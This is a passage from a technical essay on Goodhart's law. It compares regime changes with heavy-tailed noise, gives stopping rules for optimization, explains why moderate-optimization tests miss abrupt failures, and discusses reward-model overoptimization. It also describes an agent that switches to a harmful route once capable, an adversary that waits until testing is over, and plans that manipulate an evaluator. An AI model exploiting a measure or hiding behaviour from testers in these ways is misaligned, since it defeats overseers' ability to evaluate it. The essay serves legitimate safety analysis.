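M and G are linear throughout, so the limits on behaviour cause the decline, as they do in the recommender system when the spare resources run out. The circle in *Goodhart Taxonomy* is a similar limit with a curved edge. Where a limit has a flat side, G changes direction abruptly but does not jump.

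Karwowski and colleagues illustrate this with an example that has two states, two actions and two candidate measures. One measure lies halfway between the goal and the other measure. Optimizing the measure farther from the goal at first improves performance on the goal, then worsens it when the path meets the edge of the polygon and turns towards a different corner.

They also tested how common the pattern is in small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and randomly generated environments. For each world they drew a goal and a measure at random, then mixed the two to build intermediate measures. They increased the pressure by making the agent's choices less random. G rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. That figure depends on how they sampled the worlds and rewards, so it does not carry over to real systems.

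### When to stop

The geometry leads to a stopping rule for a designer who does not know G but can put an upper limit θ on its angle to M. The rule compares the latest gain in M with the distance moved in the space of behaviours. The agent should stop before the first step for which

gain in M / distance moved < |M| sin θ

where |M| is the gain per unit of distance when the agent moves straight in M's direction. For the walker, |M| is 1. If θ is 45 degrees, the right-hand side is 0.71, and the fence offers only 0.5, so the walker should stop there. If θ is 20 degrees, the right-hand side is 0.34 and the walk can continue.

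The rule rests on a worst-case argument. G could point in any direction within θ of M, and when the inequality holds, the next step would lower at least one of those possible goals. Stopping there gives the best worst-case result of any point on the path, provided that the gain in M per unit of distance never increases along it. If the gain does increase, the rule may stop at a worse point than necessary, but it still prevents a decline in G.

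This caution can stop optimization that would have helped. A walker who wanted to go south-east, also 45 degrees from M, would give up a gain of 0.97 per metre by stopping at the fence. In the experiments, the rule prevented every decline but lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the true reward on average, depending on the kind of environment. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly where avoiding a decline is essential. They also propose a less wasteful version, in which the agent stops, the designer gets better information about the goal, and optimization resumes with a smaller θ.

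If θ is smaller than the true angle, the worst case can be as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle with expert judgement or another costly way of evaluating the true reward.

In the two-route example, estimating the angle too early would make the stopping rule fail. Suppose the agent can mix the two routes in any proportion, so that its possible behaviours form a line with one route at each end. Below c = 7.4, M and G both increase towards the ordinary end, so the angle between them is 0 degrees. Above 7.4, they increase in opposite directions, so the angle is 180 degrees. A designer who measured the angle at c = 7, however accurately, would set θ to zero, and the rule would never stop the agent. The guarantee covers more optimization only within a fixed set of behaviours with fixed rewards, so it does not cover a gain in capability that changes what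 each behaviour scores.

### When more pressure does no harm

A changed region is harmless if the optimizer cannot reach it. Best-of-n can return only what the base distribution produces, so if no option in the threshold example had an M above 4, expected G would rise with every increase in n. Keeping n small gives weaker protection. A single search over 100 draws returns an option with M above 4 only 0.3 per cent of the time, but running such a search for each of 1,000 tasks would produce about three of these results on average.

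The change must also be large enough to outweigh the benefit of a higher M. If G dropped by 0.5 instead of 10 at the boundary, an option just above 4 would be worse than one just below, but expected G would still increase at every n. In the threshold example, stronger selection never lowers expected G unless the drop exceeds about 0.6.

No switch occurs if the ordinary route always scores higher than the second. The ordinary route scores 10c/(1 + c), so this would be true if the second scored 8c/(1 + c), for example. A fixed penalty on the second route would only delay the switch, because the ordinary route can never score more than 10 and the second route's original score, 2c − 6, has no upper limit. Subtracting 10 from that score moves the switch from c = 7.4 to about 12.6. A switch may also be welcome, since G would rise along with M if the second route were a better way to achieve the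 goal.

In the geometric account, G keeps rising if every side the path meets is tilted favourably enough. If M and G are highest at the same corner of the polytope, an optimizer that reaches that corner also achieves the highest possible G, however far apart the directions of M and G are.

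## Why data from moderate optimization do not show the change

A careful developer would optimize gently and check that the goal still rises with the measure before optimizing hard. In the threshold example, where G equals M up to 4 and drops by 10 beyond it, the developer would usually see no problem. In the two-route example, where a capable agent drops its ordinary method for a harmful one, the developer would see no problem until the agent switches. More data of the same kind help less than one might expect, and sometimes not at all.

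### Two worlds that agree below the boundary

Imagine two worlds in which M has the same standard normal distribution. In world A, G = M everywhere. World B is the threshold example. A developer draws 5,000 options, measures M and G for each, and finds that the highest M is 3.6. Bayes' rule gives the odds between the two worlds after seeing the data:

P(B | data) / P(A | data) = [P(B) / P(A)] × [P(data | B) / P(data | A)]

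These observations are equally probable in both worlds, so the last ratio equals 1. A developer who starts with odds of 1 to 9 on world B would therefore keep those odds even after five million observations, as long as M is below 4 in all of them.

A more sophisticated analysis cannot reveal the difference, because anything the developer computes from the data, such as a correlation, a plot or a trained predictor, is the same in both worlds. If the developer uses a procedure that leads them to conclude correctly that the measure is safe in world A, they will reach the same conclusion in world B. This holds even if G includes random noise, provided the noise has the same distribution in both worlds below 4.

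The argument requires the two worlds to match on everything in the data, including how often high values of M occur. The circle of possible points from *Goodhart Taxonomy* fails this requirement because it makes extreme points rarer. The chance that 100,000 random draws contain no M above 4 is 4 per cent without the circle and at least 90 per cent with it. Finding no M above 4 in a sample of that size would therefore favour the circle by more than 20 to 1, even if nobody had measured G.

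### When cases beyond the boundary are rare

A random sample from world B can contain a few cases above 4, and one such case is enough to rule out world A. But a sample of 10,000 draws has about a 73 per cent chance of containing none, and a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one takes about 95,000 draws. In general, if p is the chance that one draw lies beyond the boundary, a 95 per cent chance of seeing such a case takes about 3/p draws. By the same rule, a sample of 10,000 with no bad case rules out only rates above about 3 in 10,000, at 95 per cent confidence. The true rate here is about 1 in 31,600, less than a ninth of that.

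The change barely affects summary statistics, even when the sample includes it. Over the whole of world B, the drop at 4 lowers the covariance of M and G from 1 to 0.9987 and barely alters the variance of G, so their correlation is still about 0.998. A plot would show the change more clearly, because in this noise-free example a single case above 4 would sit 10 units below the line. With realistic noise, that point would be easy to dismiss. If G also varied randomly with a standard deviation of 3, eight or nine ordinary points in a sample of 10,000 would lie at least as far from the line.

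Best-of-n is exactly as likely to reach the changed region as a test with the same number of draws, so a tester who makes fewer draws than the optimizer is less likely to reach it. With 1,000 draws, the tester has a 3 per cent chance of reaching the region, while an optimizer with 100,000 draws has a 96 per cent chance.

Judging an option on G usually takes much more work than scoring it on M, but a tester only has to judge the options that score highest on M. Someone who draws 95,000 options and judges just the top one has a 95 per cent chance of discovering the drop. For best-of-n, testers are therefore limited more by the number of draws than by the number of human judgements. A developer can remove this limit by testing with at least as many draws as the system will ever use, although the test is then no longer one under moderate optimization.

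Methods that change the distribution greatly widen the gap between test and use. In the shifted bell curve at a KL divergence of 5.9 nats, 29 per cent of options are above 4. A 95 per cent chance of seeing a bad case takes nine outputs from the optimized system, compared with 95,000 draws from the base distribution.

### Validation on held-out data

The standard safeguard in machine learning is to hold out some data, fit a model to the rest, and then check the model's predictions on the held-out data. This catches a model that has fitted chance patterns in its training data. It does not help here, because the held-out cases come from the same distribution as the others. If a developer holds out 2,000 of 10,000 draws, there is only a 6 per cent chance that they include an M above 4. If they don't, the rule G = M predicts every held-out case correctly.

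A far larger validation set would contain bad cases, but they would barely affect the average error, which is the usual summary. The rule G = M is wrong by 10 in 0.00317 per cent of cases and exact in the rest, so its average error is about 0.0003. A hundred million held-out cases would include more than 3,000 of these errors, but the average would be the same. The developer would have to sort the errors by M to notice that they all occur at its highest values.

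A more demanding test is to hold out the highest values. The developer fits a rule to cases with M below 2 and checks it on the roughly 2 per cent of cases above 2. This is a good test for model insufficiency, because a rule that diverges between 2 and 4 from the true relationship would fail. In the threshold example, however, G = M passes again. Passing is evidence that the rule holds from 2 to nearly 4, but G follows a different rule above the threshold.

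### Tests with a weaker optimizer

In the two-route example, the agent takes the ordinary route every time below the switch at c = 7.4, so even an unlimited number of trials in that range would not reveal the change. A developer who tests at c = 1, 3, 5 and 7 sees M rise from 5.0 to 8.8, with G equal to M throughout. The curve 10c/(1 + c) fits these results perfectly and predicts G = 9.1 at c = 10, but the actual value is −5. The test results would have been identical if the harmful route had not existed.

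In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of problems in the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out that weak optimization may show no failure of the measure, and that stronger optimization can then bring sharply different behaviour with little or no warning. They roughly order the kinds of failure by how strong optimization must be before each starts to appear, with regressional Goodhart first, followed by causal, extremal and adversarial. A developer who has fixed the failures visible under weak optimization may therefore have fixed only the early kinds. Adversarial failures are even harder to observe, because an adversary has a reason to wait until testing is over.

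The test misses the harmful route because it records only what the agent does. That route first scores above zero at c = 3, but the agent does not use it until the switch. Between those points, a tester could instruct the agent to use the harmful route, or read the scores of the plans it rejected, and see the gap between the harmful and ordinary routes' scores narrow with every increase in capability. The tester would first have to suspect that such a route exists, or have some way of listing the alternatives.

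### Questions too far from the data

Researchers who estimate treatment effects from existing records face the same problem. A standard condition for such estimates is *positivity*, which means that every kind of person in the comparison had some chance of receiving each treatment. If doctors never gave a drug to patients over 80, researchers cannot learn its effect on those patients from records of younger ones, however many they have, without a further assumption. For an optimizer, a high value of M corresponds to the treatment. If the base distribution contains nothing above 4, positivity fails. In the threshold example, positivity technically holds because a draw above 4 is possible, but most samples of ordinary size contain no such draw.

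Analysts often use records of an old policy to predict how a new one would perform, giving more weight to the records that the new policy would make more likely. Suppose a developer uses this method for the shifted bell curve at 5.9 nats, with draws that all happen to lie below 4. As the number of such draws grows, the weighted average of G settles at about 3.0 instead of the true 0.6, because the method cannot give extra weight to cases that are missing.

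*The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (King and Zeng, 2006) describes the general problem. An analyst can fit a formula to records from the United States and reasonably estimate how much a president's approval would fall if inflation rose by 2 percentage points. The same formula produces an estimate for a rise of 200 points. The confidence interval for the larger rise is wider, but it is valid only if the formula still holds that far outside the data, and the data provide no evidence that it does.

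In *When Can History Be Our Guide?* (2007), a less technical companion paper, King and Zeng fit a straight line and a quadratic curve to simulated data between X = 1 and X = 2. The two fits are almost indistinguishable in that range but diverge greatly outside it. Over much of the range outside the data, each model's confidence interval excludes the other model's prediction. King and Zeng also repeated a well-known analysis of United Nations peacebuilding and concluded that its central causal claim rested on comparisons too far from the data for any method to support.

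King and Zeng prove a limit on how far two such models can disagree. Let g₁ and g₂ be the predictions of two models that agree at the centre of the data, and let L₁ and L₂ be the steepest slopes that the models can have. Then at any point x,

|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂) × (distance from x to the centre of the data)

With maximum slopes of 1 and 2, the models can differ by at most 3 at a distance of one unit and by at most 30 at ten units. These are upper limits, so distant predictions may still agree. The proof also assumes that neither model jumps. World B jumps by 10 at the boundary, so the limits do not apply, and worlds A and B differ by 10 as soon as M passes 4.

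Predicting between observed points (interpolation) is usually safer than predicting beyond them (extrapolation). King and Zeng imagine an analyst who knows how much foreign aid countries receive after one natural disaster in a year and after three. If aid varies smoothly, the figure for two disasters probably lies between the known figures or not far outside them, but a single bend in the curve could put the figure for four almost anywhere. Demski and Garrabrant relate regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation. The effect of noise, which produces regressional Goodhart, is easier to anticipate because the conditions have not changed.

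A plan can be far from the data even when its M is ordinary. In *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals* (2009), King and Zeng calculate that if ten variables are each divided into ten groups, it takes at least 10 billion observations to have one in every combination. A plan can therefore have an ordinary M and an ordinary value of every recorded feature, but in a combination that nobody has tried. This is true of the AI that freezes a handful of faces, so a monitor that checks only for unusually high scores would not detect the change.

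### Changes that leave traces

World B suits the pessimist, because its two rules meet at a sharp edge. Many real changes are gradual, and then the data below the boundary do carry a trace. Suppose that the 10-unit drop builds up smoothly around M = 4:

G = M − 10/(1 + exp(−4(M − 4)))

The shortfall in G is 0.003 at M = 2, 0.18 at M = 3, about 1.2 at M = 3.5 and 5 at M = 4. G now peaks near M = 3.1, and a sample of 10,000 contains about ten cases beyond the peak. A developer who measures G precisely and looks closely at the cases with the highest M could see G start to fall long before a typical search reaches M = 4.

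A developer could foresee the harm even earlier in the recommender system of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell when it starts with its whole budget in use. The gain in G per extra unit of M falls from 0.86 at M = 2 to 0.71 at M = 4 and 0.53 at M = 6. With data only up to M = 6, the developer could draw a straight line through the last two figures and predict that the gain would reach zero near M = 12. It reaches zero at M = 10, so the forecast is somewhat late, but the developer still learns that more optimization will eventually do harm.

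If the same system starts with spare resources, the trace disappears because the gain stays constant until the bend. The shape of the data below the boundary helps predict results above it when one smooth curve covers both sides. This was presumably the case when Gao and colleagues fitted curves up to n = 1,000 and successfully forecast results at n = 60,000. However, the fit below the boundary cannot show whether the same curve continues above it.

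### Systems that slow down before they tip

Ecologists have looked for a more general kind of trace, because lakes, fisheries and grasslands can collapse with little visible change beforehand. The signal that they have studied most is *critical slowing down*, in which a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches a tipping point. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, give the standard equation for the kind of tipping point that most of this research assumes:

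dx/dt = q − x²

Here x is the state of the system, such as the size of a population on a suitable scale, and q is a condition that slowly worsens. While q is positive, the system has a stable level at x = √q, and small deviations from that level shrink at a rate of 2√q. When q falls to zero, the stable level vanishes and the system moves to a distant state.

The slowdown is visible in ordinary fluctuations. If small random shocks of constant strength keep disturbing the system, the variance of x is proportional to 1/√q. Lowering q from 1 to 0.01 cuts the recovery rate from 2 to 0.2 and makes the variance ten times as large. The autocorrelation of x, meaning the correlation between its value now and its value one unit of time later, rises from 0.14 to 0.82. These changes occur before the system tips, so an observer who has never seen a collapse could in principle anticipate one.

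Experiments have confirmed the effect in some real systems. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, describe laboratory studies of yeast and cyanobacteria in which recovery slowed as the populations neared collapse. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes an experiment in a Wisconsin lake where researchers gradually increased the pressure from predatory fish, and variance and autocorrelation rose before the food web changed. According to the review, theory gives more reason to expect such signals in shallow lakes than in any other ecosystem. Even so, O’Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) titled their study *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*.

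Some tipping points give no such signal. Boettiger and colleagues describe a model in which the variance of a fast-growing prey population falls as predation approaches the level that wipes the prey out. In a model of a three-species food chain, a slight increase in random environmental variation kills off the top predator without any earlier change in the variance or skew of any population. False alarms also occur. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show warning signals but never undergo a critical transition.

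Warning methods can perform poorly even on the kind of tipping point they are designed to detect. Boettiger and Hastings used three data sets: a simulated population, water fleas that experimenters were driving towards a crash, and an Antarctic ice-core record from before a glaciation. They fitted two models to each data set, one of a stable system and one of a system approaching a tipping point, and simulated 500 new series from each model. They then set each warning method to raise false alarms in 5 per cent of the stable series and counted how many of the approaching crashes it detected.

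| Data set | Observations | Crashes caught by rising variance | Crashes caught by comparing the two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5.0% | 34% |
| Ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% |

Rising variance was almost useless as a warning on two of the three data sets, because an alarm that went off at random in 5 per cent of cases would also catch 5 per cent of crashes. Comparing fitted models worked much better because it tests for the specific pattern that the equation predicts. It also had a strong advantage, because the simulated crashes came from the same model that it tests for.

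Studying only famous collapses makes warning signals look more reliable than they are, because the signals can also precede collapses that happen by chance under constant conditions. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations under such conditions and examined 266 runs that collapsed. Many of these runs showed a stronger rise in variance or autocorrelation just before the collapse than the surviving runs did, because a population can cross the threshold by chance only through a quick series of steps in one direction, and such a series raises both statistics. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) adds that unusually large chance deviations raise the variance even when no collapse follows.

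Neither of the two worked examples would show critical slowing down, which needs a system with a continuing state that recovers from disturbances. Independent draws from a fixed distribution have no such state, and a search over them crosses the boundary by chance, much as the simulated populations collapsed by chance. The agent with two routes compares two scores, and its ordinary route does not become sluggish or erratic as the harmful route's score catches up.

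An agent that chooses less consistently would give a warning of another kind. Suppose it takes the harmful route with probability

1/(1 + exp(2 × (ordinary score − second score)))

It would then do so about once in 5,800 runs at c = 5, once in 172 at c = 6 and nearly once in five at c = 7. Ecologists call a similar pattern *flickering*. Sediment from one lake shows that its water switched between clear and turbid for years before it stayed turbid. A developer who ran enough trials at c = 6 and inspected the odd ones, perhaps with an automatic detector of anomalous behaviour, would learn of the harmful route in time. This chance fades quickly at lower capability, and with a perfectly consistent agent the developer would have no such chance at any capability below the switch.

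### What knowledge of the mechanism adds

Someone who understands how a system works may not need data from beyond the boundary. The insurer with the wind gauge can read in the maker's specification that the gauge is unreliable above 50 metres per second, or test it in a wind tunnel at 60. Boettiger and colleagues cite a case from 1978 in which knowledge of how insects, birds and trees interact, and how fast, led to a model that essentially predicted that sudden shifts were possible. In Bayes' rule, such knowledge changes the odds between worlds A and B before anyone looks at the draws. It can also suggest new measurements that would distinguish the two.

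King and Zeng agree that assumptions can justify a prediction far from the data, but only if the analyst is sure of the population behind the data, the form of the relationship, and its stability under the new conditions. They illustrate the danger with Mark Twain's example of the lower Mississippi, which was getting shorter by about 1.3 miles a year. From that rate, Twain calculated that the river must have been more than 1.3 million miles long a million years ago and would shrink to a mile and three-quarters within 742 years. Anyone who knows why rivers shorten can see that the trend must stop, but no one could tell that from the measurements alone.

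Optimization makes this kind of knowledge harder to rely on. Demski and Garrabrant accept that a Bayesian could in principle handle extremal Goodhart with a prior that gives proper weight to every possible failure, but they doubt that anyone could trust such a prior once a search has selected proposals for looking good under it. If an engineer's model of the world covers a thousand ways for a plan to go wrong and omits one, a random plan will probably not fail in the omitted way. A search over a million plans for the best predicted outcome favours plans that do, because the model's predictions leave out that failure. The engineer's knowledge is then least reliable for the plan that the search returns.

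Moderate optimization can therefore reveal an approaching change if something connects the two sides of the boundary, such as a smooth curve or an agent that sometimes tries its second-best option. Without such a connection, good results below the boundary are evidence only against changes that would have shown up there. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of no change, a 25 per cent chance of a gradual change that tests would detect, and a 25 per cent chance of an abrupt change that they would miss. If the tests find nothing, the chance of no change rises to 67 per cent, but the chance of an abrupt change also rises, from 25 to 33 per cent.

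## How a regime change differs from divergence in the tail

Random error alone can make a measure diverge from the goal at high values, even when no process changes. This is *tail divergence*, the regressional type in Garrabrant's taxonomy. In its mildest form, G is only lower than the measure suggests, but with some kinds of error G rises and then falls, as it does in a regime change.

### Normal noise

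Suppose that the measure is the goal plus random error,

M = G + noise

where G and the noise are independent, normally distributed and zero on average. The best prediction of G from M is then a straight line through the origin, with a slope equal to the covariance of G and M divided by the variance of M. Because the noise is unrelated to G, that covariance is simply Var(G), so

expected G given M = M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise))

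With a variance of 1 for G and 0.25 for the noise, the slope of expected G against M is 0.8. An option with M = 5 therefore has an expected G of 4, and noise accounts for the remaining 1 on average. The gap between M and expected G grows with M, from 0.4 at M = 2 to 1 at M = 5. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure.

Expected G still rises with M, however high M gets. Keeping the top 1 per cent of options by M gives an average G of 2.4, compared with 2.7 for selecting on G itself and zero for choosing at random. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an essay on the mathematics of noisy measures, explains why normal noise does so little harm. Normal probabilities fall off very fast. Fewer than 1 per cent of the draws that are more than 4 standard deviations above the mean are also more than 5 above it. Extreme errors are therefore too rare to account for a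 high M alone, and the typical option with a high M has both a fairly high G and a fairly large positive error.

Data from moderate values of M are enough to estimate the slope. With 200 cases, nearly all with M between −3 and 3, the slope has a standard error of about 0.03, and the prediction at M = 5 has a standard error of about 0.14. With 10,000 cases, the prediction's standard error falls to 0.02. Demski and Garrabrant describe regressional Goodhart as seemingly the easiest form to beat, "just use Bayes", which here means multiplying every score by 0.8. This correction assumes that the noise is still normal at M = 5, where the sample provides almost no evidence.

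### Noise with a heavy tail

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a value above x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show how much the effect of optimizing M depends on this property. They select the top fraction α of options by M and examine how the correlation between M and G within that fraction changes as α shrinks. They call the result the weak form of Goodhart's law if the correlation approaches zero, making further optimization useless, and the strong form if it becomes negative, making further optimization harmful.

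Normal noise produces a very weak version of this effect. With the variances above, the correlation between the measure and the goal falls from 0.89 over all options to 0.53 within the top 1 per cent and about 0.35 within the top millionth.

In the other cases, G is spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the first of these, the noise is exponential with an average of 0.1. Each extra unit of noise reduces the probability by the same factor, so once M exceeds 1, the relative probabilities of different values of G stop changing. Expected G then stays at 0.9, whether M is 1.5 or 15.

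Now suppose the error follows a power law, with a density proportional to 1/x^3.5 above some small minimum. G = 1 is about 4,400 times as likely as G = 0 when M = 1.1, because G = 1 requires an error of only 0.1. The ratio falls to 11 at M = 2 and 1.4 at M = 11, and it keeps approaching 1. An error of 11 is almost as likely as an error of 10, so a very high M carries almost no information about G. As M increases, expected G climbs close to 1 and then falls back towards 0.5, its average with no selection. The regime hasn't changed, because the error has the same distribution for every option.

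El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a strict rule of thumb from such cases. When the correlation between M and G is 0.9, selecting more narrowly than roughly the top half can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14 per cent, and safely selecting the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995. Their own results show the rule can be far too strict. When both the goal and the noise follow power laws, the decline in one of their examples starts only around the top 1 in 4 million, whereas the rule predicts it near the top 1 in 256. If the goal has the heavier tail, M becomes a better and better guide as selection tightens. With log-normal noise, their numerical calculations gave a rise, a fall and then a second, higher rise, but they could not prove this pattern.

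*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives more general conditions, again for noise that is independent of G. If the noise has a heavy tail, and one heavier than G's by somewhat more than a linear factor, expected G returns to its base average as the cutoff on M rises. If the tail of the noise is lighter than any exponential and G has no upper bound, expected G grows without limit.

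Kwa and colleagues also show that a limit on KL divergence does not help against heavy tails. Suppose the probability that M exceeds t is 1/t³ for large t. A model that produces outputs with M above 1,000 in 0.5 per cent of cases, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average M by at least 5 at a KL divergence of about 0.07 nats. Producing outputs with M above a million in five cases per million also raises the average by at least 5, at a divergence of only about 0.00014 nats. If M were standard normal, a divergence of 0.07 nats could raise its average by at most 0.37. A divergence that small can barely move the average of a light-tailed G, so the average of M can grow without limit while the average of G stays almost unchanged. The theorem proves only that such behaviour is possible. They think it more likely that training would increase both M and the KL divergence.

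Tests of two open-source reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, found little sign of heavy tails. The larger model's scores for 16,000 outputs of a chat model looked roughly normal, although its scores for sequences of random tokens were ambiguous. Because sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, the tests also included a search for token sequences with high scores. The best one scored only 1.9 above the chat model's average and was so improbable that using it in 1 per cent of cases would add about 13 nats of KL divergence from the chat model while raising the average score by about 0.02.

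This is puzzling because light-tailed independent noise should never make the goal decline, yet Gao and colleagues had measured it rising and then falling. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are not independent of quality, because outputs that exploit a reward model's errors may have features that people dislike. They concede that a better search might find a heavy tail, or that the reward models in the earlier experiments might have had one.

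Independent noise also cannot make selecting on the measure worse, on average, than choosing at random, whatever the shape of its tail. An option with a higher G needs less luck to reach any given cutoff, so at least as large a share of the good options passes as of the bad ones. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* sets this result as an exercise. A regime change can make selection worse than random. In the threshold example, where G equals M up to 4 and M minus 10 above it, expected G falls to −5.5 from a base average of almost exactly zero.

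### Noise that depends on the goal

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. If G and the noise are jointly normal with covariance c, the slope becomes

(Var(G) + c) / (Var(G) + Var(noise) + 2c)

With the earlier variances, a covariance of 0.4 lowers the slope from 0.8 to 0.68, and a covariance of −0.4 raises it to 1.33, so G is expected to exceed M. The slope is always positive if G varies more than the noise. If the noise varies more, a strong negative covariance can make the slope negative. For example, a noise variance of 4 and a covariance of −1.5 give a slope of −0.25. But the line is still straight, so the measure would be misleading at ordinary values too, and nobody would adopt it. Majka and El-Mhamdi call the case with a positive slope *benign*, because G keeps rising even though its correlation with M among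 the top options goes to zero.

In their other example, the goal G is never negative and averages 1, and the noise tends to be large when G is small. As the cutoff m on M rises, expected G shrinks roughly as 1/m² for one choice of tail, so it is about 0.01 at a cutoff of 10. With a lighter tail it shrinks faster, for instance as 1/m³, although the results for independent noise would suggest the reverse. Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve the word "strong" for cases like this, where the goal falls toward its minimum as the cutoff rises. The earlier power-law example is only weak by that definition, because expected G returns to its average.

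Light-tailed noise can also make the average G rise and then fall as the cutoff on M increases, if the spread of the noise depends on G. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which G is standard normal and the noise averages zero at every G. The noise has a variance of 4 when G is between −1 and 1, and there is no noise otherwise. This is like a judge who scores very good and very bad answers exactly but ordinary ones erratically. Among options with M of at least 1, the average G is 0.74. At a cutoff of 4, it drops to 0.32, because nearly all the options that pass are ordinary ones with large positive noise.

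By direct calculation, the average then recovers slowly towards 1, reaching 0.50 at a cutoff of 8, rather than going to zero as Kwa and colleagues state. It recovers because, even among lucky ordinary answers, the better ones need less luck to reach the cutoff. Their point still holds, because G stays bounded, whereas it would grow without limit with independent normal noise.

A few hundred carefully judged answers would reveal that this judge is erratic in the middle. The worst case in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's paper is much harder to detect. In that case, G is at most zero and averages −1, and the noise has the same mean and variance at every value of G. Only the tail of the noise differs, becoming heavier as G gets worse. Selection on M then drives expected G down without limit. A developer who checked the measure for bias and spread would find nothing wrong, because the noise varies with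 G only in its rarest errors.

### The differences side by side

| | Independent normal noise | Independent heavy-tailed noise | Regime change |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | The distribution of the noise at each value of G | The same | Only the rule below the boundary |
| What moderate data can estimate | The slope, and so expected G at high M | The middle of the noise, and its tail roughly | The rule below the boundary |
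| Shape of expected G as M rises | A straight line with a slope between 0 and 1 | Can rise and then fall, but not below the base average | Any shape, including a sudden drop below the base average |
| What more data of the same kind buy | A more precise correction | More large errors, and so a better estimate of the tail | Very little until a case crosses the boundary |
| Which remedy works | Choose the highest M and expect less from it | Select less strictly, or find a measure with fewer huge errors | Stay below the boundary, or learn what happens beyond it |

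In the first row, the noise has the same distribution at each value of G, but the relation between G and M may still differ among selected groups. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the regressional type is not Goodhart's law at all. If a seven-foot player is still better on average than a six-foot one, then height is still a good measure and no regularity has collapsed. Height was an imperfect guide before anyone selected on it, and it is no worse among the tallest players. The post notes that correlations shrink when the range of M is narrow, but suggests that the taxonomy meant something else. It proposes reserving the name for failures beyond the error that everyone should have expected. Under that definition, normal noise would not count, but heavy-tailed noise might well count, because it can make a helpful measure useless.

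### A rare process or a heavy tail

Some people suspect instead that the extremal type is only the regressional type at high strength. A sensor with rare faults shows why the two are hard to separate. Its noise usually has a variance of 0.25, as before, but one reading in 1,000 is faulty and has noise with a standard deviation of 10. Faults occur independently of G.

| M | Share of such readings that are faulty | Expected G |
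|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4% | 2.4 |
| 4 | 6% | 3.0 |
| 5 | 68% | 1.3 |
| 6 | 99% | 0.1 |

A statistician could describe this as a single noise distribution with occasional huge errors, or as a regime change in which a different process produces the measure above about 5. Both descriptions lead to the same predictions. Wadlow's height is hard to classify for the same reason, since a pituitary disorder is a separate process but also helps explain the upper tail of the distribution of human height.

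Manheim and Garrabrant classify failures in which the decision-maker has ignored a cause of M. If the cause is distributed like the error the decision-maker assumed, it only makes regressional Goodhart worse. If its distribution is different, the failure is model insufficiency, and if its effect is nonlinear, the failure is a regime change. Under this rule, the faulty sensor would count as model insufficiency, which gives the same numbers a third label.

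A more useful guide is what the available data could have revealed. A sample of 10,000 readings contains about ten faults, most of them far from the line. An attentive engineer could estimate how common and how large they are, and work out that expected G peaks near M = 4. If the fault were a thousand times rarer, the sample would probably contain none, but expected G would still collapse at nearly the same point, falling from 4.1 at M = 6 to 0.3 at M = 7. For the engineer, a fault that never occurs in the data is effectively a new regime, even if a larger sample would have shown it to be noise.

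*Take Goodhart Seriously* claims that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that without a mathematical description of the error, nobody can tell a harmless measure from one that will fail. This is too strong for the common fault, because the sample describes the error well enough. The claim is correct for the rare fault and for any regime that leaves no trace in the data.

Regime change and divergence in the tail stop being interchangeable descriptions when something can cause the second process on purpose. A search over independent readings finds faults only as often as they occur. An agent that learns to trigger the fault makes it common, so its old frequency of one in 1,000 no longer predicts how often it will occur. A reply to *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* makes this objection to models of independent noise. An expert who reads a research proposal can ordinarily judge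 it well, but if the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation, the expert's opinion no longer tracks its quality at all. According to the reply, there is no reason to expect the resulting error to behave like random noise. The essay itself acknowledges that independence fails in practice, partly because more ambitious plans are both harder to evaluate and more likely to have large effects.

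Garrabrant separates the types by asking what happens when G and M are jointly normal. The extremal failure disappears, because expected G stays linear in M at every value, but the regressional gap remains. When points are again confined to the circle, expected G eventually falls as M rises. The extremal type is therefore more than a larger amount of normal noise. However, this comparison does not distinguish it from heavy-tailed noise, which also departs from the normal case. Evidence for that distinction has to come from G falling below its base average, from errors that depend on G, or from knowledge of how the high values arose.

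### High HDL cholesterol

Any of these explanations could apply to one case from medicine. High-density lipoprotein (HDL) carries cholesterol in the blood, and for decades studies found that people with more HDL cholesterol had fewer heart attacks. Doctors came to call it good cholesterol, and drug companies set out to raise it. Here the measure is the HDL concentration, and the goal is a longer life without heart disease.

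*Extreme high high-density lipoprotein cholesterol is paradoxically associated with high mortality in men and women* (Madsen, Varbo and Nordestgaard, 2017) covers 52,268 men and 64,240 women followed in two Danish population studies, more than 10,000 of whom died. Mortality was lowest at an HDL cholesterol level of 1.9 millimoles per litre in men and 2.4 in women, and higher on both sides. Men at 3.0 or above died at about twice the rate of the lowest-risk group (95 per cent confidence interval 1.44 to 2.95). For women at 3.5 or above, the ratio was 1.68 (1.09 to 2.58).

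Measurement noise probably does not explain this. Noise that is independent of health could at most pull the top group's risk back to the population average. The doubling is relative to the lowest-risk group, so it doesn't prove that the top group did worse than average, but it looks large for noise alone.

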